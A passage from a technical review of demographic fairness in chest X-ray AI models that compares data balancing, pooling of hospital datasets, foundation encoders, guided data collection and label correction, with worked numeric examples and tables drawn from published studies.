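where P(y) is the share of images with label y, P(z) is the share from group z, and P(y, z) is the share with both. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use this formula to define joint balancing. For "No Finding" in Black patients, the weight is 0.368 × 0.2 / 0.088, or about 0.84.

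| Procedure | White patients: "No Finding" / other | Black patients: "No Finding" / other | "No Finding" rate, white and Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 / 5,200 | 880 / 1,120 | 35% and 44% |
| Dropping, by group | 700 / 1,300 | 880 / 1,120 | 35% and 44% |
| Repeating, by group | 2,800 / 5,200 | 3,520 / 4,480 | 35% and 44% |
| Dropping, by group and label | 880 / 880 | 880 / 880 | 50% and 50% |
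| Weighting, by group and label | 2,944 / 5,056 | 736 / 1,264 | 37% and 37% |

Balancing by group alone leaves each group's "No Finding" rate unchanged. A network that can detect race can therefore still give Black patients higher "No Finding" scores for the same visible signs. This form of balancing may help a network rank images from an underrepresented group, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a gap between groups at the decision threshold.

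Joint balancing makes the "No Finding" rate the same for both groups in the training set, so race no longer helps a model predict it. But it also makes the model less well calibrated. In the hospital the rate is still 44% for Black patients and 35% for the other group, so a model trained as if both were 37% will underestimate how often Black patients have no finding, and a shared threshold will correspond to different risks in the two groups.

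Joint balancing is difficult when a finding is rare. MIMIC-CXR has about 58,800 images of Black patients, of which about 435 (0.74%) are labelled "fracture". Cutting the other three groups (Black patients without a fracture, and white patients with and without one) to 435 images each would leave about 1,740 of the 287,000 images of Black and white patients. If the developer repeated images instead, each of the 435 would have to appear more than 500 times to match the white patients without a fracture, and the network could memorise them. Weighting has a similar problem because it gives a few images a very large influence. Schrouff and colleagues warn that weighting gives more variable results and may work poorly in very large networks. Developers can also generate synthetic images to fill the smallest groups.

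### Balancing against other methods

Zhang and colleagues compared balancing with ordinary training and eight other methods. They balanced the data by repeating images from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. Of the eight other methods, one trained a separate model for each group, four were designed to equalise error rates, and three gave more weight to groups or images with a high loss. Every method used a DenseNet-121 to predict "No Finding", pneumothorax or fracture in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert.

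They judged the methods mainly by their results in the worst-off group. For "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, no method significantly outperformed balancing on any measure. They describe this result as representative of the other labels and of CheXpert. Balancing outperformed ordinary training in some comparisons, especially in AUROC.

The age gap in AUROC for "No Finding" remained with every method, even though better training data should help most with differences in ranking.

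Three of the methods that did close gaps added a penalty to the loss for differences between groups in the scores of images with the same label. A number λ set the strength of the penalty, and at λ = 0 each method was identical to balancing. A large λ equalized the groups' sensitivities and false positive rates, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened for every group. A model can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every image the same score, so a small gap alone is poor evidence that a method works.

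### A race-balanced set for pretraining

Lotfinia and colleagues balanced the images used to pretrain some of their encoders. Their MIMIC-CXR training set had 180,300 images in five categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, white and other). The smallest category had 5,576 images, so they took that many from each. This left 27,880 images and discarded 85% of the data.

They pretrained six encoders on the balanced set, using two network sizes and three training objectives: matching two distorted copies of the same image, predicting the labels, and matching images to their reports. They also pretrained encoders on the full set and fitted the classifiers for the 13 findings as in their main experiment.

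| Pretraining data | Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate | Median gap within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| Race-balanced set | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| None (random weights) | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

They also compared 78 pairs of models that differed only in pretraining data. Across test patients from all hospitals, the race gap in false positive rate changed significantly in 15 pairs, growing in seven and shrinking in eight. The race gap in AUROC did not change significantly in any pair.

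These results make it unlikely that balancing an encoder's pretraining data by race will fix a gap at the decision threshold. They are weaker evidence about balancing in general, because the classifiers still learned from ordinary, unbalanced images and could pick up the different disease rates at that stage. The balanced set was also less than a sixth the size of the full set, so the loss of data may have offset any benefit of balance. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would have separated the two effects.

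### When balancing removes a dependence

Even joint balancing can fail, and Schrouff and colleagues explain why with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. They divide the content of an image into a part linked to the disease but not the group, a part linked to the group but not the disease, and a part linked to both. Call the first part x_D. Joint balancing produces a model that is accurate and does not rely on the group if two conditions hold in the balanced data:

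- E[y | x] = E[y | x_D], meaning that the rest of the image adds nothing to the prediction of the label y.
- x_D is independent of the group z given y, meaning that sick patients look alike in both groups, and so do healthy patients.

Suppose 100 of 500 women and 300 of 500 men in a training set have a disease. A shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients, whatever their sex. Among women, 80 sick and 80 healthy patients have the shadow, so a woman with the shadow has a 50% chance of disease. Among men, the numbers are 240 and 40, and the chance is 86%. A network that recognises sex can therefore estimate the chance of disease more accurately in this training set by using it.

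Joint balancing gives sick women a weight of 2, healthy women 0.75, sick men 0.67 and healthy men 1.5. After weighting, the patients with the shadow count as 160 sick and 60 healthy in each sex. Their chance of disease is therefore 73% whether they are women or men, so knowing their sex no longer helps predict disease.

Now suppose the shadow appears in only 50% of sick women, perhaps because doctors scan them at an earlier stage. The weights stay the same, but the women with the shadow now count as 100 sick and 60 healthy, so their chance of disease is 63%, while for men with the shadow it is still 73%. Sex therefore still helps the network predict disease, even though the two are unrelated in the weighted data as a whole. Weighting also doesn't change which images show the shadow, so a model that relies on it will find 80% of the sick men but only 50% of the sick women.

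Schrouff and colleagues showed both outcomes with images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and in training, a strip of coloured noise at the top of the image was strongly related to the answer. On test images without this relation, accuracy in the worst-off group was 38% after ordinary training and 84% after joint balancing. When they added a green cross whose position was also related to the answer, but balanced only for the colour, worst-group accuracy was 56%. When the colour depended on both the group and the digit, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

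Chest drains could play the same role as the green cross. Balancing by sex and pneumothorax does not remove the link between drains and pneumothorax, and developers can't balance for drains unless they have recorded which images show them.

It is also unclear which causal graph fits a chest X-ray dataset. Schrouff and colleagues expect balancing to work when the label causes the image content and the label's link with the demographic group is spurious, but usually not to be optimal when the image content causes the label. A disease causes a shadow on the X-ray, but the label usually comes from a radiologist's report on the image, so the causation arguably runs in both directions.

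### Which shares make a difference

A group's share of the data is a poor guide to how well a model works for it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better results for men than for women in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and the best results for patients aged 40 to 64. It attributes these differences to the make-up of the training data. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for race in models that generate text from MIMIC-CXR images. White patients were the largest group, but none of the baseline models worked best for them. Black patients almost always had the best results, with less than half as many images. Neither comparison varied the groups' shares of the data, so other differences between the groups could explain both results.

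Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied each group's share of the training data. They first trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion on 33,237 randomly chosen MIMIC-CXR images. They then continued training on sets of 22,353 images, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with nine runs for each share. For each pair of groups, they fitted a straight line relating the model's performance on a group to that group's share. The table shows the slopes, which estimate the gain from raising a group's share from 0% to 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the proportion of healthy patients correctly classified as negative.

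| Groups | Gain in AUROC | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| White and non-white patients | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Women and men | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Under 60 and over 60 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Frontal and side views | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Portable and fixed machines | 0.016 | 0.026 |

Changing the race and sex shares made almost no difference, while the X-ray view and the type of machine had small but clear effects. Larrazabal and colleagues did find losses, but their 2020 models had never been trained on chest X-rays of the missing sex, whereas the Boston model had already been trained on images of both sexes before the shares changed. Alloula and colleagues also grouped patients as white or non-white, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian patients. They tested only one finding, and Weng and colleagues found that the effect of the share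 varies between diseases.

To explain the differences between the rows, Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model's internal features separate that group from the others. They measure separation by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups' features have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Let ε be an upper limit on this distance among patients with the same label. If two models share the same features and differ only in their last layer, the difference between their accuracies in group a satisfies

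|acc₁(a) − acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |acc₁ − acc₂|,

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies over all patients. With ε = 0.05 and overall accuracies that differ by 0.01, changing the shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most 0.11.

This limit may be too loose to be reassuring about sex. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, predicted patients' sex from the features of a CheXpert disease model with an AUROC of 0.93. That requires a distance ε of at least 0.6, which is too large for the inequality to rule anything out. The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Across the groups in the table and several others, the share of the training data had a larger effect when the distance was larger, including when Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch.

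They then tested balancing on CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large models that other researchers had pretrained on more than a million images each. Balancing the data for further training by view or type of machine raised average accuracy within the groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital that starts from such a model and already has some images of every group may therefore get more from a limited budget by varying the views and machines than by including equal numbers of women and men.

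### Tests at other hospitals

Few studies have tested balancing on its own at a hospital that supplied no training images. Weng and colleagues did so by training on either ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert and testing on the other, but only for sex and pneumothorax. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on images from its training hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues used encoders pretrained only on Boston images, but their classifiers were trained on Stanford images too. Researchers have also tested 3,456 chest X-ray models, including some trained with resampling, at other hospitals, and separate experiments have used balanced sampling with heart scans.

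Mottez and colleagues tested weighted sampling on CheXpert but did not report its results on MIMIC-CXR, their external dataset, so their study doesn't show whether balancing reduces group gaps at other hospitals. On CheXpert, they compared weighted sampling and other forms of full retraining with a method that needs less computation, which replaces only the network's last layer with a set of decision trees. This method reduced group gaps about as much or more. They then combined it with active learning, in which the model repeatedly selects the images it is least certain about for the next round of training. The training set grew from 15,000 to 35,000 images, and the gaps between sexes, age groups and races shrank in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

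Their measure also makes the gaps hard to interpret. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of positive calls that are correct, and therefore on how common the disease is. In their data, 18.3% of images of Black patients and 11.5% of images of white patients were labeled as showing an enlarged heart, so the measure would differ between the two groups even if the model ranked their images equally well.

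## Adding images from more hospitals or from chosen patients

Developers can add new patients instead of rebalancing the images they already have. They can either pool images from several hospitals or choose which patients to collect images from next.

### Pooling three hospitals

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) made an early argument for pooling datasets. They trained DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and then on all three together. For each label, they calculated the difference in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups, then averaged these differences over all labels.

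| Training and test data | Labels | Average sex gap in sensitivity | Average age gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 8 | 0.045 | 0.215 |
| CheXpert | 14 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 14 | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 14 | 0.190 | 0.413 |

The pooled model had the smallest gaps for both sex and age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggested that combining large datasets reduces the bias that comes from how each one was collected.

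However, the comparison is not like for like. The three datasets share only eight labels, so the pooled average leaves out some of the labels with the widest gaps. In ChestX-ray14, for example, the age gap for emphysema was 1.00, meaning that the model detected every case in one age group and none in another, probably because there were only a few cases. Each model was also tested on held-out images from the same source as its training data, so the pooled model was tested on a larger and different set of patients. Larger groups reduce the part of a gap that is due to chance.

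The pooled data had no information on race, so the study can't show whether pooling would have reduced the race gap of 0.226 in MIMIC-CXR. The study also included no test at a hospital outside the pool.

### How a second hospital can make a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained one DenseNet-121 on a hospital's frontal X-rays and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both models on the same held-out patients from the two hospitals. Four datasets and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

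They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, rather than by race or sex. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images the same, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

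They attribute the losses to differences in how common each disease is:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Suppose a developer pools CheXpert and PadChest to detect pleural effusion. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of an effusion are 0.67 at Stanford and 0.064 in Alicante. If the image shows signs that are five times as common in patients with an effusion as in patients without one, the odds rise fivefold, which gives a risk of 77% at Stanford and 24% in Alicante. With a threshold of 50%, a model that recognises the hospital flags the image only if it comes from Stanford. It will therefore tend to miss effusions in Alicante and give false alarms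 at Stanford.

Networks can very easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained networks on a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of each X-ray, and the networks identified the right hospital out of four 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The internal features of the disease models also separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training images.

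The pattern of errors suggests that the models used this information. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the worst group did worse, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly by a guess based on their hospital and fell for the others. The damage also tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that information about the hospital helps a model more when the disease is hard to see.

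One remedy is to make the disease rates equal by dropping healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower rate. Matching PadChest to CheXpert's rate of pleural effusion this way would mean discarding about 85,000 of PadChest's 100,000 frontal images. In the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, balancing improved on unbalanced pooling in 45, but it also beat the single-hospital model in only 33 of those 45. Where pooling had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it removed so much data. Overall, models trained on a balanced pool did worse than single-hospital models in 27% of comparisons, or 16% when the number of images was held constant.

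Some of these losses may be less serious than they look. The disease rates at the two hospitals are real, so a model that uses them can still estimate each patient's risk correctly at both. Accuracy within a group also depends on the decision threshold, so a separate threshold for each hospital might recover some of the accuracy lost by pooling. The danger is greater at a third hospital, where the model may apply Stanford's disease rate to an image because the scanner resembles Stanford's, even though the scanner is not evidence of disease there. Compton and colleagues did not test that case.

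A hospital shortcut leads to a gap between races if the pooled hospitals treat different populations. Neither study measured this. Their results don't contradict each other, because pooling could narrow the average gap between women and men while the model misses more sick patients at one of the hospitals.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, also found mixed effects outside imaging. When they added data from other hospitals or departments to the intensive-care records used to train models, performance within patient groups sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. Many intuitive rules for choosing a source were unreliable. They recommend combining new data with recalibration of the model.

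### Encoders trained on very large collections

Perhaps two or three hospitals are too few. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has pretrained on a very large dataset and that can be adapted to many tasks.

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a proprietary encoder pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 from India and the rest from the US. They fitted small classifiers to its features using 76,205 CheXpert images, and compared them with the DenseNet-121 they had trained on the same images for their earlier study. They matched the race groups in the test set as they had in that study.

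The foundation model did worse than the DenseNet-121 overall, and for pleural effusion it did worst for Black patients. With the simplest classifier, its sensitivity was 73% for white, 76% for Asian and 62% for Black patients, compared with 78%, 80% and 72% for the DenseNet-121. False positive rates were nearly the same for both models. The AUROC was lower by 0.04 for Black patients and 0.03 for the other two groups, so the decision threshold accounts for most of the increase in the sensitivity gap.

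For "No Finding", the difference in sensitivity between men and women grew from 4 percentage points to between 6 and 9, depending on the classifier, while the AUROC gap stayed at about 0.02. The race gap did not widen for every label. For an enlarged heart, the difference in sensitivity between the highest and lowest of the three race groups was 8 points with either model, although the foundation model was much less sensitive in all three.

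Glocker and colleagues could not retrain the encoder because its developers gave outsiders access only to its output, whereas the whole DenseNet-121 had been trained for the task. A frozen encoder may lose information needed to identify a particular disease, whatever data it was trained on, so these results should not be blamed on the Indian images.

The problem persists with newer encoders. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of attaching a classifier to Rad-DINO, a widely used chest X-ray encoder. The most elaborate gave the highest AUROC for all eight labels. For pneumonia, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the simplest. But the AUROC gaps between races and sexes shrank for some labels and grew for others. The gaps were largest with the encoder's early layers, which carried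 the least information about race, so weak demographic encoding does not guarantee small gaps. All the tests used MIMIC-CXR.

A model might also avoid biased disease labels by learning directly from radiologists' reports. CheXzero, a 2022 model, learns to match X-rays with the text of their reports. To check an X-ray for pneumonia, it compares how well the image matches "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has no pneumonia". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on the five public datasets and compared it with three radiologists.

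On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected three findings about as well as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. But its false negative rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, particularly between white men and Black women.

The radiologists' smaller gaps are a useful benchmark, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. CheXpert has few Black patients, so the test set of 666 images contains few Black women, and even fewer with any given disease. The reported p values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, appear to come from treating 1,000 random resamples of these images as independent observations. Averaging the three radiologists' results would also reduce some of the noise in them, but not in the model's.

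Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in PadChest, each with more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7. False negative rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. Some of these gaps are based on very few cases.

CheXzero and a DenseNet trained on disease labels had almost the same AUROC for "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR (0.85 and 0.84). CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on that dataset, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four. Choosing a model by its fairness at the training hospital would therefore often have led a developer to the less fair option for other hospitals.

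CheXzero was trained on chest X-rays from only one hospital, so this is not a test of pooling images from several hospitals. Small gaps between groups also don't always mean that a larger model is better. *FairLLaVA* found small gaps in several general-purpose and medical models that write reports from chest X-rays, but their reports were poor for every group. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest race and age gaps on one measure of report quality, but its score was less than half the best model's.

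### Estimating which group needs more images

The smallest group in a dataset may not be the best one to collect more images from. In the 2020 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, a group's share of the positive cases was significantly correlated, across labels, with its relative sensitivity in only 6 of 33 tests. In ChestX-ray14, women made up 45% of consolidation cases and 45% of pneumothorax cases, but the model's sensitivity for women was 16 percentage points lower than for men on consolidation and 5 points higher on pneumothorax.

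Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a measure called AEquity for deciding whom to add. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. For chest X-rays, the procedure works as follows:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. They used 512 images of Black patients and 512 of white patients, about 3% of the data.
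2. Pass the images through a pretrained network and keep its features fixed. For each finding and group, train an autoencoder on increasing numbers of images and record the average squared reconstruction error.
3. Fit a curve to the error as the number of images grows, and use its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, to estimate a sample size. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of this number, so a value of 7 corresponds to 128 images. A higher value means that the group is harder to learn.
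4. Repeat the calculation for both groups together, and compare the result with the separate values.

The last step is meant to distinguish a group that is under-sampled from one that is harder to learn. If the two groups' images vary in similar ways, images of one group help the autoencoder reconstruct those of the other, and the combined value is no higher than the separate ones. In that case, Gulamali and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers from both groups. If combining the groups raises the value, at least one group's images vary in ways the other's do not, and the researchers recommend collecting mainly from the group with the higher value.

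The measure can also help choose a label, because a large difference between the groups' values for the same label may mean that the label stands for different things in each group. The researchers used it this way for health-care costs, a label that understates how sick Black patients are, but not for chest X-rays, where they had no better labels.

AEquity does not show why a group is harder to learn. The cause could be more advanced disease, more varied scanners or wrong labels, and each needs a different remedy. Because the autoencoder only reconstructs features, AEquity also measures how varied the images are, which isn't quite the same as how hard it is to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

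The decision rule also leaves some room for interpretation. When Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to predicting deaths with data from a US health survey, the values were 6.6 for Black participants, 7.0 for white participants and 7.0 for the two groups combined. Their published rule would favour collecting data from white participants, but they gave priority to Black participants.

### What guided collection achieved

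Gulamali and colleagues simulated the collection of chest X-rays by drawing up to 30,000 images from existing data. They report that, with a ResNet-50, AEquity reduced the AUROC gap between Black and white patients by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding. They also tested a larger network, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The table shows the AUROC for white and Black patients on the five findings where AEquity led them to favour one group in the larger network's training data.

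| Finding | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Transformer, before | Transformer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
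| Enlarged heart | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.86 |

The clearest success is atelectasis in the ResNet-50, where the AUROC rose by 0.05 for Black patients and did not fall for white patients. The 96.5% reduction is for an enlarged heart, where the gap was originally only about 0.01. For consolidation, the gap narrowed, but the model became worse for both groups.

The transformer was already more accurate, and guided collection made little difference to it. Its two large gaps, for pneumothorax and consolidation, were almost unchanged. For pneumonia, the AUROC for Black patients rose by about 0.01, enough to reverse a small gap. This suggests that much of the ResNet-50's benefit came from correcting a weak model, and a hospital would presumably prefer the transformer.

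Gulamali and colleagues also compared Black patients on Medicaid with white patients using other measures. They report that the gap fell by 33.3% for the false negative rate, 68.7% for the false positive rate and 94.6% for precision (the share of positive calls that are correct), but by only 14.4% for sensitivity. Sensitivity and the false negative rate add up to 100%, so the gap in percentage points is always the same for both. The two reductions can differ only if the researchers measured relative differences, which makes the percentages hard to translate into missed diagnoses.

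They tested every model on held-out patients from the same data and report no test at another hospital. It is therefore unknown whether a group that is harder to learn at one hospital is also harder to learn at others, or whether the improved models would keep their smaller gaps there.

A small sample may also not show which patients' images to collect later. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) retrained two foundation models to detect enlarged hearts in PadChest, using only patients under 60 or only patients aged 60 and over. Each training set had 5,000 negative images and between 100 and 500 positive ones. EVA-X, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, did better when trained on older patients with 100 positives, but slightly better when trained on younger patients with 500. With DINOv3, a model pretrained on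 general images, the advantage shifted toward older patients as the number of positives grew.

Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues measured performance over all test patients with average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve. With 100 positives, EVA-X scored about 0.64 when trained on older patients, 0.60 on younger patients and 0.54 on a mixture. With 500 positives, the three scores were within 0.02 of each other. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test patients but not for chance differences between training runs, so some of these reversals may be noise. Even so, advice based on the first few hundred cases may not hold as thousands more are added.

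### Choosing images by the model's uncertainty

Active learning selects individual images instead of groups. In each of ten rounds, Mottez and colleagues added to the training set the 2,000 CheXpert images with the least certain predictions. If predictions are less certain for patients for whom the model performs poorly, this should add more of their images without anyone specifying a race or sex. Mottez and colleagues do not report which groups the selected images came from.

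The study changed the classifier as well as the data. Mottez and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with decision trees built by XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This meant fitting about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. The network with XGBoost and active learning had smaller gaps on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR than the original network or the network with XGBoost alone.

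Part of this improvement can't be due to the choice of images, because XGBoost reduced the gaps on CheXpert even without active learning. Active learning also worked better with XGBoost than with full retraining of the network. In addition, Mottez and colleagues tuned the settings of their models with the score

AUPRC − (Δsex + Δage + Δrace),

where AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve and each Δ is the gap in it between groups. They were therefore selecting directly for small gaps, which is a change to how the model is chosen and not to its data.

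XGBoost with active learning did better than XGBoost alone, so the selected images may have helped. Measuring how much would require training the same classifier, tuned the same way, on the same number of randomly chosen images. Without that comparison, the result supports the full method but provides little evidence about the effect of active learning by itself.

The gains were modest in the one example with error rates. Among women with pleural effusion, the full method reduced the share of missed cases from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, but the share rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The largest difference between the groups fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance if the groups were small.

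## Correcting diagnostic labels and patient records

If a program mislabels one group's images more often than another's, adding patients to the dataset repeats the error on a larger scale. The same program usually labels the test set too, so testing doesn't reveal the problem.

### How wrong labels create a gap or hide one

The CheXpert program sometimes labels an X-ray with a disease that the radiologist's report rules out. Rafferty and Rajan's *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient who was X-rayed "to evaluate for pneumonia". The radiologist saw no sign of pneumonia, but the program labelled the image as pneumonia. Most programs also give one label to the whole study, so an image can be labelled with a disease that is visible only in another view.

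Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. In both groups, a model detects 80% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. Group A's labels are all correct, but in group B the program labels 80 of the 800 healthy patients as having pneumonia, bringing the number of positive labels to 280. The model flags 160 of the sick patients and 8 of the mislabelled ones. Its apparent false negative rate in group B is therefore 40% (112 of 280), compared with 20% in group A (40 of 200), although it works equally well for both groups.

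More generally, if a share w of a group's positive labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's own, then

apparent FNR = (1 − w) · FNR + w · (1 − FPR),

where FNR and FPR are the true false negative and false positive rates. With the rates in this example, each percentage point of wrong positive labels adds 0.7 points to the apparent false negative rate.

Sick patients can also be labeled negative, a concern Bernhardt and colleagues raised about the test data. Suppose instead that doctors overlooked pneumonia in 50 of group B's sick patients, so their labels are negative. The last two rows of the table compare a model that still detects 80% of these patients with one that has learned to flag none of them.

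| Group and labels | True false negative rate | Apparent false negative rate | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all correct | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| B, 80 healthy patients labelled sick | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| B, 50 sick patients labelled healthy | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| B, same 50, model repeats the mistakes | 40% | 20% | 9% |

The model in the last row misses twice as much disease in group B as in group A, and no test against these labels can detect this difference.

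### Whether labels are worse for some groups

Zhang and colleagues checked the accuracy of automatic "No Finding" labels by demographic group. A radiologist read the report text, without the X-rays or any other patient information, and judged whether each report described no finding. The "No Finding" labels were correct only 64.1% of the time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, but it did by age. They were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40.

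This may explain part of the age gap in AUROC that remained with every training method they tried. If a share w of the "No Finding" labels belong to randomly selected sick patients, and all other labels are correct, the apparent AUROC is (1 − w) · AUROC + w · 0.5. With w = 0.36, a model with a true AUROC of 0.86 would score 0.73. Better test labels would correct that figure, but a new threshold or a balanced training set would not.

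Mottez and colleagues compared how often radiologists expressed uncertainty about patients from different groups in CheXpert. The rates were similar, so they concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps between groups in their models' performance. But this comparison would miss reports that are confident and wrong, including those where the radiologist overlooked a disease.

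Both checks also treat the radiologist's report as correct, so neither could show whether doctors overlook disease more often in one group. That possibility is central to the dispute over the 2021 underdiagnosis result.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had interpreted the gaps in their 2021 study as underdiagnosis by the models. Besides their point about disease rates, Bernhardt and colleagues noted that this interpretation requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the 2021 study split each dataset at random, so the training labels would then be largely correct too, and the models could not have learned their bias from them.

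The objection holds for bias that a model inherits from its labels. It doesn't apply when a model misses more disease in one group because it was trained on few of that group's images or relied on a shortcut. Testing the model against correct labels would reveal those misses.

Bernhardt and colleagues added that the labels were too noisy for small groups, citing an F1 score of 0.76 for "No Finding" in CheXpert. Zhang and colleagues cite a lower score of 0.54 for MIMIC-CXR. A second objection, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), appeared in the same journal.

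The original authors answered both. According to the magazine The Pathologist, they agreed with points about disease rates, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of a language-processing tool for the "No Finding" label. They still maintained that the datasets contain biases that need to be addressed before hospitals use the models.

Later evidence partly supports the critics. When Glocker and colleagues matched the test patients, most of the race gap for "No Finding" disappeared, but they used the same automatic labels. It is still unknown how much underdiagnosis would remain with correct labels. Measuring this would require a relabelled test set with enough patients in every group.

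### How accurate the public labels are

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often the first and second radiologists agreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
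| Pneumonia | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% / 30% | 30% / 40% |

Overall, neither radiologist agreed with more than 60% of the labels in either dataset. If the radiologists are right, the error rate in the worked example, where 29% of positive labels are wrong, is modest for pneumonia. But wrong labels don't explain all of the disagreement. Rafferty and Rajan treated the datasets' "Lung Lesion" label as lung cancer, and many lesions are not cancer. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, mostly because one saw the labelled disease and the other saw nothing or couldn't tell. They checked only 20 images per label, so an agreement of 40% could easily be 20% or 60% in the full dataset.

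When at least one radiologist rejected a label, Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report. It supported the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and in more than 80% of cases in MIMIC-CXR, so they blame much of the noise on the program that reads the reports. By contrast, Chambon and colleagues found that automatic labels matched the reports well but the images poorly. However, they were describing the best of several sets of labels, whereas Rafferty and Rajan audited the original ones. A better program can easily correct labels that come from misread reports, but if the report itself is wrong, someone has to look at the image again.

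The audit does not break down agreement by patient group, so it can't show whether label errors cause a group gap.

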